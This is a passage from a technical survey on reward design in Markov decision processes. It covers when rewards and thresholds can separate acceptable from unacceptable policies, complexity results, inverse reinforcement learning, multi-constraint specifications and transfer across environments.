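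The proof uses policy improvement. If a deterministic policy isn't optimal from every state, switching its action at some state makes it better from that state and no worse from any other. Repeating this never returns to an earlier policy, and there are finitely many policies, so it ends at one that is optimal from every state. This gives a path of single-state changes along which the value from the start state never falls. The value can stay level for a step if the agent doesn't yet visit the changed state.

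Such a path can start at any policy g in G. If it ever left G, the first policy outside G would be on the fringe and have at least g's value. But every fringe policy's value is at least 2m below g's. The path therefore stays in G, so G contains a policy that is optimal from every state.

From any policy b outside G, there is a path to a policy that is optimal from every state. If this policy isn't the one already found in G, we can extend the path by changing it into that one, one state at a time. Each policy along the extension combines optimal actions, so the value stays at its maximum. The whole path therefore leads from b into G without the value falling. The last policy before the path enters G is on the fringe and has a value of at most c − m, so b's value is also at most c − m.

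For example, if the designer accepts only π11, the fringe is π12 and π21, and the program leaves out π22. This is safe because V22 = V12 + V21 − V11 in the two-state environment, so if π21 is worse than π11, π22 is worse than π12.

Each acceptable policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, so the fringe has at most

|S|(|A| − 1)|G|

members. Abel and colleagues give the bound as |A||G|, which leaves out the number of states. With four states and three actions, a single acceptable policy has eight neighbours, but their bound allows only three. The corrected number is still polynomial in the size of G, so their conclusion that the algorithm runs in polynomial time is unaffected. They also compare every acceptable policy with every fringe policy, while the program above needs only one inequality per policy because it has c as an unknown. With twenty states and four actions, that is at most 61 inequalities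 for each acceptable policy.

However, G can be huge. The rule "never take the fourth action in the first state" accepts three quarters of all policies, which is about 8 × 10¹¹ policies with twenty states. For a rule like this, the visited-pair test gives a reward without solving any program. But for other specifications with very large G, a computation that takes polynomial time in the size of G can still be too slow.

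The shortcut also requires a complete specification. If the designer accepts π11, rejects π22 and leaves the other two policies unsorted, no rejected policy is one change away from G, so a program with constraints only for rejected neighbours would leave π22 unconstrained.

### Rewards with only a few possible values

A linear program can set rewards to any real number. In Theorem 4.5, Abel and colleagues show that the problem can become much harder if rewards are limited to finitely many values. In their version, the reward depends on the next state and must be 0 or 1, and the designer lists pairs of policies in which one must be worth more than the other. Deciding whether such a reward exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

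Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as an environment. In the puzzle, each clause joins three statements with "or", where each statement is a variable or its negation, and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that all the clauses hold. In the environment, the agent makes a single choice, and each action is a lottery over final states:

- Two actions lead with certainty to two reference states. Requiring one to be worth more than the other forces their rewards to be 1 and 0.
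- Each variable has a "true" state and a "false" state, and an action that leads to either with equal probability. Requiring this action's value to be strictly between 0 and 1 forces exactly one of the two states to have reward 1.
- Each clause has an action that leads with equal probability to the states for its three statements. Requiring its value to be above 0 forces at least one of them to have reward 1.

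A suitable reward therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If fractions were allowed, a reward of 0.5 in all the variables' states would satisfy every requirement, even if the puzzle had no solution.

The printed proof mistakenly requires the action's value to be below 1, instead of above 0, for clauses made up of negated variables. Making every variable true would then satisfy all the requirements, so the answer would always be yes. Requiring a value above 0 for every clause fixes this.

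The theorem is about rankings, but the same idea works for acceptable and unacceptable policies. The designer accepts the action for the reference state with reward 1 and rejects the action for the reference state with reward 0. The designer also accepts a lottery that leads to the first state with probability 30% and otherwise to the second, and rejects the same lottery with the probability lowered to 20%, so the threshold must be above 0.2 and at most 0.3. All the clause actions and the equal-probability variable actions are accepted too. For each variable, the designer rejects an action that leads to each of the variable's two states with probability 18% and otherwise to the reference state with reward 0. If both of the variable's states had reward 1, this action would be worth 0.36 and pass the threshold. The requirements therefore again force exactly one of them to have reward 1.

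This difficulty arises because the reward depends on the next state. The agent makes only one choice, so a reward on state-action pairs could be 1 for each accepted action and 0 for each rejected one.

The problem can also become harder when the designer has to choose which policy to aim for. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, a network defender tries to lure an attacker to fake targets. The attacker already has its own reward, and the defender can only add to it in certain states and within a fixed budget. The paper cites earlier results showing that a linear program is enough to induce one specific policy. Finding the reward that leads to the best outcome for the defender is NP-hard in general. The paper solves its version with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

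### What is lost with fewer features

Designers often make the reward a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), because setting a separate reward for every state-action pair is impractical in a large environment. The linear program then solves for the weights and uses feature totals in place of occupancy measures. The program is smaller, but weighted sums can represent fewer reward functions.

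Suppose the only feature in the two-state environment is whether the agent takes a1. A positive weight ranks the policies in the order π11, π12, π21, π22, and a negative weight reverses the order. A threshold can then realise only 7 of the 15 complete specifications, compared with 13 when every state-action pair can have its own reward. "Take a1 in s0" is one of the 7, but "take a1 in s1" is not. The second rule accepts π21 and rejects π12, but a positive weight makes π12 worth slightly more because the agent visits s0 slightly more often. A negative weight makes π22 worth the most, and the rule rejects π22.

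A reward that depends only on the state gives all four policies the same value, so the program returns a margin of 0 for every specification that accepts some policies and rejects others. In general, state-only rewards can separate policies only by how often the policies visit each state. These visit totals have a fixed sum, so they vary in at most |S| − 1 dimensions, compared with |S|(|A| − 1) for state-action pairs. With ten states and four actions, that is 9 dimensions instead of 30.

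Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, claim a more drastic loss when one infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. At each time step, they compare the features of the expert's actions with those of the other actions available in the same states. If no hyperplane separates the two groups at any step, they conclude that only a reward of 0 everywhere makes the expert optimal.

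A reward can make the expert optimal even when no single cut-off separates the expert's actions from the alternatives, because an action only has to beat the alternatives in its own state. Suppose the agent starts in one of two states and makes a single decision, and each action is scored on one feature. In the first state, the expert's action scores 1 and the alternative 0.8. In the second, the expert's action scores 0.6 and the alternative 0.4. No cut-off separates 1 and 0.6 from 0.8 and 0.4, but a reward equal to the feature makes the expert optimal in both states.

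### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The margin idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour, and it predates the study of which tasks a reward can express. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) used linear programs to infer the reward. Their main difficulty was that many rewards make the observed policy optimal, including a reward of 0 everywhere, so they looked for a reward that distinguishes that policy as much as possible from worse policies.

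Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a search for a separating hyperplane. One of their examples was motorway driving. They could drive competently, but did not think they could write down how to weigh speed, following distance and lane changes. Their algorithm needs only the expert's feature totals, and works as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
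2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is very small, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng note that step 2 is the same problem that a support vector machine solves, with the expert labelled +1 and the other policies −1. A support vector machine is a standard method for separating two classes of data with the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between them. Abbeel and Ng limit the Euclidean length of the weight vector instead of each weight separately, so the step is a quadratic program rather than a linear one.

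Abbeel and Ng's algorithm adds policies one at a time, so it doesn't need a list of all of them. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The designer here wants a reward that separates policies, but the algorithm succeeds when separation fails. At that point, some mixture of the policies it has found has nearly the same feature totals as the expert, and therefore nearly the same value under any weights of limited size. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward.

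### Imperfect and labelled behaviour

Recent work uses similar inequalities when there is no perfect expert. Kim and colleagues give each of their imperfect demonstrators a declared limit ε on how far its value falls below the optimum. Checking this limit directly would mean comparing each demonstrator with every other policy. They avoid this by adding an unknown v(s) for each state and requiring

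v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for every state-action pair. If we multiply each of these inequalities by ρ(s,a) for any policy and add them up, the flow equations cancel everything on the left except v at the start state. So v(start) is at least r·ρ for every policy. It is then enough to require that v(start) exceed each demonstrator's value by no more than its ε. No suitable reward is lost, because the true optimal values satisfy the same inequalities. The linear program has only |S||A| + |S| unknowns, however many policies there are.

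These constraints require some policies to be nearly optimal but don't require any policy to be bad, so a constant reward satisfies all of them. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average value and the value of a baseline policy known to be much worse, which in effect serves as B.

An experiment tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. Under the inferred reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20, averaged over 20 random maps. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits a probabilistic model to all the demonstrations together, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The standard method tends to reward whatever the demonstrators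 do often, including their shared mistakes.

They also tested an approximate version on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The inferred score was higher for the optimal response than for a nearly optimal one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than chance. These are favourable tests, because the experimenters designed the demonstrators to have complementary knowledge. The method also depends on the declared limits, and a limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown.

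*Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers an expert whose shortfall lies in a known range, from L to U. The upper limit gives linear constraints like those above, but the lower limit does not, because it requires at least one policy to beat the expert by L without specifying which. One could run a separate linear program for each candidate policy, but there may be exponentially many. The benefit of a positive L is that it rules out a constant reward, under which the expert would be optimal.

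*Learning from Failures* applies the margin idea to labelled language model outputs. It treats each output as a single action, so the comparison between policies reduces to a margin between the scores of a good output and a bad one.

People's labels are often inconsistent, and then there may be no reward that satisfies all the constraints. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows for this with a soft margin, where the expert's action should score at least 1 higher than each alternative and the program penalises any shortfall. A designer could treat policies the same way, by asking for a margin of 1 between acceptable and unacceptable policies and minimising the total shortfall.

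Minimising the total shortfall may produce a reward that separates nothing. In the XOR-like task, the total shortfall is at least 4 under any reward and threshold. A reward can reach 4 by misclassifying π11 badly and classifying the other three policies correctly. Setting every reward to 0 also gives 4, with a shortfall of 1 for each policy. If the program also penalises large rewards, as soft-margin methods usually do, it will return the all-zero reward.

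## What can be done when one hyperplane is not enough?

If no single reward and threshold can express a task, the designer can use several reward-threshold pairs and accept only policies that pass every threshold. Miura defines a task by d rewards r₁, …, r_d and d thresholds c₁, …, c_d, and a policy is feasible if its value under each rᵢ is at least cᵢ. Constrained decision problems also have another reward to maximise, which Miura leaves out.

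The policies that satisfy one constraint lie on one side of a hyperplane, so the policies that satisfy all the constraints lie in a convex region with flat sides. The earlier two-stage rule, which allows no use of a2 in s0 and at most 2.37 discounted uses in s1, is a pair of such constraints.

### Limiting an action from both sides

Miura's example is the XOR-like task, with G = {π12, π21} and B = {π11, π22}. It uses two rewards. Taking a1 earns 0 under both, and taking a2 earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second. The thresholds are 2 and −8. The visit counts at γ = 0.9 give these values:

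| Policy | First value (at least 2) | Second value (at least −8) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 0 | 0 | No |
| π12 | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| π21 | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| π22 | 10 | −10 | No |

The discounted steps add up to 10, so at most 8 uses of a2 means at least 2 uses of a1. The two constraints therefore require at least 2 discounted uses of each action. They keep a diagonal band of the rectangle that contains the two acceptable corners and excludes the other two. The first threshold can be any number above 0 and up to 4.74, and the second any number above −10 and up to −5.26.

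The robot that must go round the block in either direction also needs only two constraints. Suppose the block has four corners, the robot starts at one of them, and each step takes it to a neighbouring corner. A full circuit in either direction brings it back every four steps, so it makes 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91 discounted visits to the start. If it turns back at the first corner, it returns every two steps and makes 5.26 visits. If it turns back later, it shuttles between two other corners and never returns, so it makes 1 visit. Requiring at least 2 and at most 3 discounted visits to the start accepts both circuits and rejects the other 14 deterministic policies.

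The same idea works for much larger tasks. Suppose an agent can travel between any two of ten cities, and the designer accepts exactly the deterministic policies that visit every city before returning to the start. A policy that returns after k steps repeats the same loop forever and makes 1/(1 − γᵏ) discounted visits to the start. At γ = 0.9, this is 1.54 for a complete tour and at least 1.63 for any shorter loop. Requiring between 1.5 and 1.6 visits separates the 362,880 complete tours from the about 3.5 billion other deterministic policies.

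### When enough constraints will do

Miura's Proposition 1 states when some number of constraints is enough:

**For finite G and B, some d ≤ |B| rewards and thresholds realise the specification exactly when no policy in B has an occupancy measure in the convex hull of G's occupancy measures.**

If some unacceptable policy b is in G's hull, then b satisfies every constraint that all policies in G satisfy, however many constraints there are. This follows from the same averaging argument as for Proposition 2.

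Now suppose that no unacceptable policy is in G's hull. For each b in B, Proposition 2 applied to G and {b} gives a reward and threshold that accept all of G and reject b. Using one such constraint for each b gives |B| constraints. Every acceptable policy satisfies all of them, and every unacceptable policy fails at least its own.

The condition is weaker than the one for a single reward because it no longer involves B's hull. In rock-paper-scissors, two constraints can accept the even mixture and reject the three pure policies, which no single threshold can do. The even mixture plays scissors 3.33 times in discounted terms, while the pure policies play it 0, 0 and 10 times, so the designer can require a discounted count of scissors between 1 and 8.

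If B is infinite, a finite number of linear constraints may not be enough. For example, under Milosevic and Scherf's limit on how far an agent may stray from a reference policy, the acceptable set is convex with a curved boundary. Finitely many linear constraints define a set with flat sides, which can approximate the acceptable set but not match it exactly.

By the proposition, constraints can realise every consistent specification of deterministic policies (Corollary 1). Each unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope, and consistency ensures that no acceptable policy shares it, so it lies outside G's hull.

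We can also write the rewards directly. For an unacceptable policy b, let the reward be 1 for any action that differs from b's in a state that b visits, and 0 otherwise. A policy with value 0 never departs from b, so it has the same occupancy measure as b. Every acceptable policy therefore has a positive value, and the threshold can be the smallest of these values. In the XOR-like task, a reward of 1 for a2 excludes π11 and a reward of 1 for a1 excludes π22, both with a threshold of 4.74. These are Miura's constraints with tighter thresholds.

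### A task that needs 512 constraints

The bound |B| is often far too high, as the tours show, but some tasks need that many constraints. Suppose the agent chooses between a1 and a2 in each of n states, and its choices don't affect the discounted number of times it visits each state. The designer accepts a deterministic policy if it takes a2 in an odd number of states and rejects it if the number is even. The accepted and rejected sets each contain 2^(n−1) policies. With two states, this is the XOR-like task.

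No constraint that accepts all of G can exclude two unacceptable policies b and b′. To see why, pick a state where they take different actions and swap those two actions. The number of states with a2 changes by one in each policy, so both new policies, g and g′, are acceptable. Together, g and g′ use the same actions in each state as b and b′ do, and visits don't depend on the policy, so under any reward

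V(b) + V(b′) = V(g) + V(g′).

As in the XOR-like task, this means no constraint can accept g and g′ while excluding both b and b′. Each constraint therefore excludes at most one unacceptable policy, so the task needs 2^(n−1) constraints, or 512 with ten states.

In *Lower Bounds on the Sizes of Integer Programs Without Additional Variables*, Kaibel and Weltge (2013) study how many linear inequalities are needed to describe a set of points with whole-number coordinates. They call a set of excluded points a hiding set if the line segment between any two of them meets the convex hull of the accepted points. Each inequality can exclude at most one member of a hiding set. They credit the idea to Jeroslow, who proved in 1975 that the odd-even task needs exactly 2^(n−1) inequalities and that no other division of the same points needs more.

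The upper bound for policies follows from pairing those that differ only in the last state, which gives 2^(n−1) pairs. Each pair forms an edge of the polytope, so one constraint can exclude the pair's unacceptable members and no other policy.

The odd-even task is the worst case, but most complete specifications also need a great many constraints. With twenty states and two actions, by Cover's bound, one hyperplane can split the deterministic policies in fewer than 2³⁴⁰ ways. So 3,000 constraints can express at most 2^1,020,000 specifications, a negligible share of the 2^1,048,576 possible ones.

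The number of constraints also depends on which quantities they can use. Kaibel and Weltge represent a tour by a list of zeros and ones that shows which roads it uses, and prove that separating the tours from all other whole-number points takes exponentially many inequalities in the number of cities. The visit counts of a discounted agent also reflect *when* it returns, which is why two constraints were enough above. (They separate only deterministic policies, however, and the margin shrinks as the number of cities grows.)

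Kaibel and Weltge also show that extra variables can avoid the exponential growth. For example, one can describe the odd-even rule by adding a variable for each step of the count to record whether the total so far is odd. Constraints on a policy's values have no such variables unless the designer changes what the agent's state or reward records.

### Finding the fewest constraints is hard

Constraints are easy to find if their number doesn't matter. The designer can solve one linear program for each unacceptable policy, as in the proof of Proposition 1. Using as few constraints as possible is harder, because the designer then has to choose which constraint excludes which policies. After that choice, the designer can again find each constraint with a separate linear program. But with two constraints and 50 unacceptable policies, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to assign each policy to one constraint.

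Megiddo (1988), in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, proves that deciding whether two hyperplanes can enclose one finite set of points and exclude another is NP-complete. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist even for two constraints, although a proposed solution is easy to check.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into points in a space with one dimension for each true-or-false variable. The origin is accepted, as are the points at distance 1/7 from it in both directions along each axis. The corresponding points at distance 1/6 are excluded. After rescaling, both constraints have the form "a weighted sum of the coordinates is less than 1". Every weight must then lie between −7 and 7 to satisfy the constraints at the accepted points. To exclude the points at distance 1/6, one constraint must have a weight above 6 on each axis and the other a weight below −6, though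 which constraint has which can differ between axes. The first constraint's weights therefore encode a choice of true or false for each variable, and the second's encode the opposite. Additional accepted points rule out choices that violate the puzzle's clauses.

If visits don't depend on actions, the occupancy measures of deterministic policies are the corners of a box, so they cannot be at such points. Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, note that Megiddo's proof does not work for the corners of a cube and give a different proof. They studied a neural network with two hidden units, each of which applies a threshold to a weighted sum. If the output unit requires both hidden units to fire, the network is equivalent to two constraints.

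In terms of policies, their proof starts with n states and a list of groups of states. The puzzle is to divide the states into two classes so that no listed group lies entirely in one class. The specification

- accepts the policy that always takes a1,
- rejects every policy that takes a2 in exactly one state, and
- accepts, for each listed group, the policy that takes a2 in exactly those states.

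If one constraint excluded all the one-state policies of a listed group, switching to a2 in any single state of the group would push the value below the threshold. Switching to a2 in every state of the group would lower the value further, so the constraint would also exclude the group's acceptable policy. Two constraints that realise the specification must therefore divide the states as the puzzle requires.

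Conversely, a solution to the puzzle gives two constraints, one for each class. In each constraint, the rewards are set so that switching to a2 lowers a policy's value by 1 in each state of that class and raises it by n in any other state. The threshold is half a unit below the value of always taking a1, so the constraint rejects the one-state policies in the class. It accepts the group policies because every group has a state outside the class, where the gain of n outweighs all the losses.

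The specification in this proof leaves most policies unsorted. A complete specification would list all 2ⁿ policies, so the result doesn't show that finding the fewest constraints is hard relative to the length of that list.

Megiddo also proves that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if both the number of hyperplanes and the dimension are fixed. In d dimensions, an algorithm needs to consider only the hyperplanes determined by groups of at most d + 1 points, and a few choices about their coefficients. This is practical for the rectangle but not for ten states and four actions, where the dimension is 30 and there are more than 10²⁵ ways to choose 31 policies out of 100. Fixing only the dimension isn't enough, because separating points in the plane with a given number of lines, combined in any way, is also NP-complete.

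### Methods for moderate problems

*Computational Aspects of Relaxation Complexity* (Averkov, Hojny and Schymura, 2021) uses a mixed-integer program to compute the exact smallest number of inequalities for finite sets. It also gives a lower bound that extends the idea of hiding sets. The bound uses a graph of the unacceptable policies, in which two policies are connected if the line segment between them meets G's hull. No single constraint can exclude two connected policies. If each policy is given the colour of a constraint that excludes it, connected policies therefore have different colours, so the number of constraints is at least the number of colours the graph needs.

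In the odd-even task with ten states, all 512 dots are connected to each other, so the bound is exact. The bound can also be too low. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the even mixture isn't on the segment between any two pure policies, so no dots are connected. The bound is therefore 1, but the task needs two constraints.

A designer who wants a safety margin may need more constraints, because a constraint that excludes several policies at once may pass very close to an acceptable policy. Averkov and colleagues show that the required number of constraints never falls as the margin grows. *Efficient MIP Techniques for Computing the Relaxation Complexity* (2022) also uses mixed-integer programming and covers the case with a margin.

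Astorino and Gaudioso (2002), in *Polyhedral Separability through Successive LP*, use an approach that takes less computation. They fix the number of hyperplanes and reduce an error function step by step, solving a linear program at each step to find a direction that lowers the error. The function is piecewise linear but neither convex nor concave, because the error is calculated differently for acceptable and unacceptable policies. An acceptable policy must pass every constraint, so its error depends on its worst result and is a maximum of linear functions. An unacceptable policy has to fail only one constraint, so its error depends on whichever one it comes closest to failing, which involves a minimum.

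A descent method on such a function can stop at a point where every small change makes things worse, even though a distant choice would separate the sets. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that the designer needs more constraints. Miura names this method as a starting point for a future reward design algorithm.

### Averages of acceptable policies

Adding linear constraints can never exclude a mixture of acceptable policies. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They observe several demonstrators who obey the same unknown constraints but pursue different goals, such as drivers who take different routes. Any mixture of the demonstrators' policies must also satisfy the constraints, so the convex hull of their occupancy measures is safe. This hull is also the largest set guaranteed to be safe without further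 assumptions, and a finite number of linear constraints can describe it.

If the demonstrators in the two-state environment are π12 and π21, the hull is the diagonal between them. A policy that takes a2 with probability 51% in both states is outside this hull but inside Miura's band of acceptable policies. Lindner and colleagues have no examples of unacceptable behaviour, so they cannot tell how far beyond the hull the safe policies extend.

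For other tasks, having to accept averages is a serious problem. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the start and then goes round the block clockwise or anticlockwise forever. By the recovery formula, an ordinary randomised policy has the same occupancy measure. At the start and the opposite corner, this policy picks either direction with equal probability on each visit. At the other two corners, it moves away from the start with probability 55% and back towards it with probability 45%. A robot following this policy wanders back and forth, but it satisfies every set of constraints that both full circuits satisfy.

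### Joining constraints with "or"

The designer can exclude the wandering robot by accepting a policy only if, out of a discounted total of 10 steps, it makes at least 9 clockwise *or* at least 9 anticlockwise. Each full-circuit policy makes all 10 in one direction, so it is accepted. The wandering robot makes 5 in each direction, and every deterministic policy that turns back makes more than 3 in each, so none of these reaches 9 in either direction.

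Megiddo shows that a given set of hyperplanes can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" to separate the two sets of points exactly when each pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable point lies on opposite sides of at least one hyperplane. One such rule has a group of constraints for each acceptable policy, requiring a policy to be on the same side of every hyperplane as that acceptable policy. The rule accepts any policy that satisfies at least one group. Any two different points can be separated by a hyperplane, so rules of this kind can realise every consistent finite specification, even if it includes randomised policies.

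Allowing "or" in a rule can also make it much shorter. In the odd-even task, the designer can set the reward for a2 in each state to 1 divided by the discounted visits to that state, and the reward for a1 to 0. A deterministic policy's value is then the number of states in which it takes a2. With ten states, the designer can accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, or from 2.5 to 3.5, and so on through the range 8.5 to 9.5. This takes one reward and ten thresholds instead of 512 constraints.

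The drawback is that the accepted set is no longer convex. Two demonstrators could both be acceptable while a mixture of them was not, which would invalidate Lindner and colleagues' inference. Finding the best acceptable policy would require searching under each group of constraints separately and comparing the results.

Even with more computing power, no rule based on expected discounted visits can accept one policy and reject another with the same occupancy measure. A robot that tosses a coin once to choose between the two circuits and then repeats that circuit forever does what the designer wants, but it has the same occupancy measure as the wandering robot. Constraints joined by "and" must accept both robots if they accept the two circuits, and the rule with "or" rejects both.

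## Does a reward that separates in one environment separate in another?

So far the environment has stayed fixed, and each policy has been a single point in the occupancy polytope. If the transition probabilities change, the points move, because the same policy now visits states at different rates. The reward stays the same, so a hyperplane that separated the old points may no longer separate the new ones. A reward written for a simulator may therefore fail to separate acceptable from unacceptable policies when the agent runs in another environment.

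### One program for several environments

Abel and colleagues show in Proposition 4.6 that, given a finite list of environments with the same states and actions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds one reward that works in all of them or establishes that there is none. The algorithm collects the constraints from every environment into one linear program. For a threshold realisation, each environment i contributes the same constraints as before, with its own occupancy measures and threshold cᵢ, but all environments share the reward r and the margin m. A designer who also wants a single threshold can replace every cᵢ with c.

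The proof of Proposition 2 extends to this case. In each environment, take a point xᵢ in G's hull and a point yᵢ in B's hull. A common reward has to give every difference xᵢ − yᵢ a positive value. For finite G and B, no such reward exists exactly when some choice of points and non-negative weights wᵢ, adding up to 1, gives

Σᵢ wᵢ·(xᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.

The hulls can therefore be disjoint in every single environment and the task still fail, because differences from separate environments cancel.

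### Swapped action effects

Abel and colleagues' Theorem 4.7 states that a task can be realisable in each of two environments without any one reward realising it in both. In their example, the agent moves from s0 to s1 or s2 with equal probability, whatever it does. In the first environment, a1 then keeps the agent where it is and a2 moves it between s1 and s2. In the second, the effects of a1 and a2 are swapped. The designer accepts the policies that take a1 in s1 and a2 in s2, and rejects all others.

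At γ = 0.9, the discounted visits to s1 and s2 are:

| Actions in s1, s2 | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 (acceptable) | 8.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 8.55 |
| a1, a1 | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| a2, a2 | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| a2, a1 | 0.45, 8.55 | 8.55, 0.45 |

Abel and colleagues' proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. Such a reward has to be higher in s1 than in s2 to work in the first environment, and lower in s1 than in s2 to work in the second, so no such reward works in both under either reading.

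If the reward can depend on the action, the example is easy to solve. One solution is a reward of −1 for a2 in s1 and for a1 in s2, and 0 for everything else. In both environments, the acceptable policies then have value 0, those with one wrong action have −4.5, and those with two have −9.

In the first environment, a state-only reward of 1 in s1, −1 in s2 and 0 in s0 gives values of 8.1, 0, 0 and −8.1, in the order of the table. Apart from scale and a constant, these match the values under the action-based reward, so nothing in the first environment favors either reward. In the second environment, the state-only reward gives the acceptable policies −8.1, the lowest value. Potential shaping has the same problem because the shaping term contains the transition probabilities. A term that shifts all values equally in one environment generally does not in another.

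### Optimal realisations often carry over

The action-based reward is the 0/−1 reward from the visited-pair test, and its success here is an instance of a general result. Suppose every policy reaches every state in each of several environments. The set U of pairs that acceptable policies visit is then the set of pairs they choose, which does not depend on the transitions. An unacceptable policy therefore visits a pair outside U either in all of these environments or in none. So if a specification, complete or not, has an optimal realisation in one of them, the same 0/−1 reward realises it in all of them, and the designer can write that reward without knowing any transition probabilities.

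Even if policies can miss some states, it is enough for the environments to have the same *possible* transitions, because the test does not depend on how likely each transition is.

If the possible transitions differ, a common reward may not exist, even with a separate number for each state-action pair. Take the three-state tree from earlier, where a leads to s1, b leads to s2, and the agent then chooses between c and d forever. In a second environment, a leads to s2 and b to s1. The designer accepts acd and bdc, rejects bcd, and leaves the other policies unsorted. The specification passes the visited-pair test in each environment:

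- In the first, bdc and bcd both go to s2, where bdc uses c and bcd uses d. The reward for c in s2 must therefore be higher than the reward for d.
- In the second, acd goes to s2 and uses d. For acd to be optimal, the reward for d in s2 must be at least as high as the reward for c.

No reward meets both requirements, but a threshold realisation does exist. A reward of 1 for taking a in s0, d in s1 or c in s2, and 0 otherwise, gives both acceptable policies a value of at least 1 in each environment and gives bcd a value of 0.

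### A majority rule in three environments

Abel and colleagues "suspect" that examples like theirs also exist for rewards on state-action pairs. Under the threshold reading, the following complete specification confirms this. There are three states and two actions, and a deterministic policy is acceptable if it takes a1 in at least two of the states. The agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. In environment i, the state at each step, including the first, is drawn at random, with probability one half for state i and one quarter for each of the other two. At γ = 0.9, the expected number of discounted visits is 5 for state i and 2.5 for each of the others.

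Let rᵢ be the reward gained by choosing a1 instead of a2 in state i. Each environment on its own has a separating reward. In environment 1, one such reward gives 0 for a2 and has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = r₃ = 2. Each state where the agent takes a1 adds 5 to the policy's value, so acceptable policies have values of at least 10 and unacceptable ones at most 5.

A common reward would have to satisfy three inequalities. In environment 1, the policy that takes a1 only in states 2 and 3 must be worth more than the policy that takes it only in state 1, so 2.5·r₂ + 2.5·r₃ > 5·r₁. Together with the counterparts from the other environments, this gives

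2r₁ < r₂ + r₃,
2r₂ < r₁ + r₃,
2r₃ < r₁ + r₂.

Adding them up gives 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) < 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃), which is impossible.

Any two of the three environments have a common reward, so a designer who checked them in pairs would miss the problem. For example, r₁ = r₂ = 1 and r₃ = 2 works for environments 1 and 2. When no reward works for every environment in a finite list, at most |S||A| of those environments are enough to prove it. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, which bounds how many points are needed to express a weighted average.

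Letting the reward depend on the next state solves the example. The reward is 1 when the agent takes a1 and lands in a different state, and 0 otherwise. In every environment, acceptable policies have values of at least 3.75 and unacceptable ones at most 2.5. This works because averaging the same r(s,a,s′) over next states gives a different r(s,a) in each of the three environments.

### How precisely must the designer know the environment?

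For optimal realisations, the designer needs to know only which transitions are possible, and sometimes not even that. For threshold realisations of finite specifications, approximate knowledge of the environment is enough if the margin is large. Abel and colleagues' conclusion from Theorem 4.7, that the designer "must know precisely which environment" the agent will inhabit, is therefore too strong.

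Suppose that for every state-action pair, the absolute differences between the assumed and true transition probabilities add up to at most η. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy's value changes by more than γη/(1 − γ)², which is 90η at γ = 0.9. A reward with margin m therefore still separates the policies at the same threshold if 90η is less than m. When the designer accepts every policy in the two-state environment except π22, the largest margin is 4.74, so η can be as large as 0.05. This tolerance shrinks quickly as γ approaches 1, because errors accumulate over more steps.

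Sometimes a designer can also choose a reward that separates the policies by knowing just one fact about the environment. In the majority example, suppose actions still don't affect how often each state is visited, and every state gets less than half of the visits. Then a reward of 1 for every use of a1, with a threshold of 5, always separates acceptable from unacceptable policies, because an acceptable policy takes a1 on more than half of its discounted steps and an unacceptable one takes it on less than half.

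### Tasks about what the agent could do

In all these examples, the set of acceptable policies stays the same when the environment changes, but for many instructions it changes too. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent must always have a way back, even if it never uses it, and the environment's transitions determine which policies meet this requirement. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

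A modal reward is a function of the state, the action and the whole transition function. Skalse and Abate show in Theorem 3 that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies just as the modal reward does, but that no ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". The first part holds because substituting the known transition function into the modal reward leaves a number for each state-action pair. The second part is true by definition, since "vacuous" means that a single ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment, so the substantive question is whether a given task is vacuous.

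The return task is not, as a small example shows. From the start state, a1 leads to room x and a2 to room y. In either room, a1 keeps the agent where it is. In the first environment, a2 leads from x back to the start, but y has no way out. In the second, a2 leads from y back to the start, and x has no way out. Compare two policies:

- go to x and take a1 there forever
- go to y and take a1 there forever.

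The designer accepts the first policy and rejects the second in the first environment, and does the opposite in the second. But at γ = 0.9, each policy makes the same discounted visits in both environments, 1 to the start and 9 to its room. Every reward therefore gives it the same value in both, so no reward can rank the two policies correctly in both. A reward that depended on the whole history would fail too, because the histories are also identical. The environments differ only in what a2 does in the rooms, and neither policy takes a2 there.

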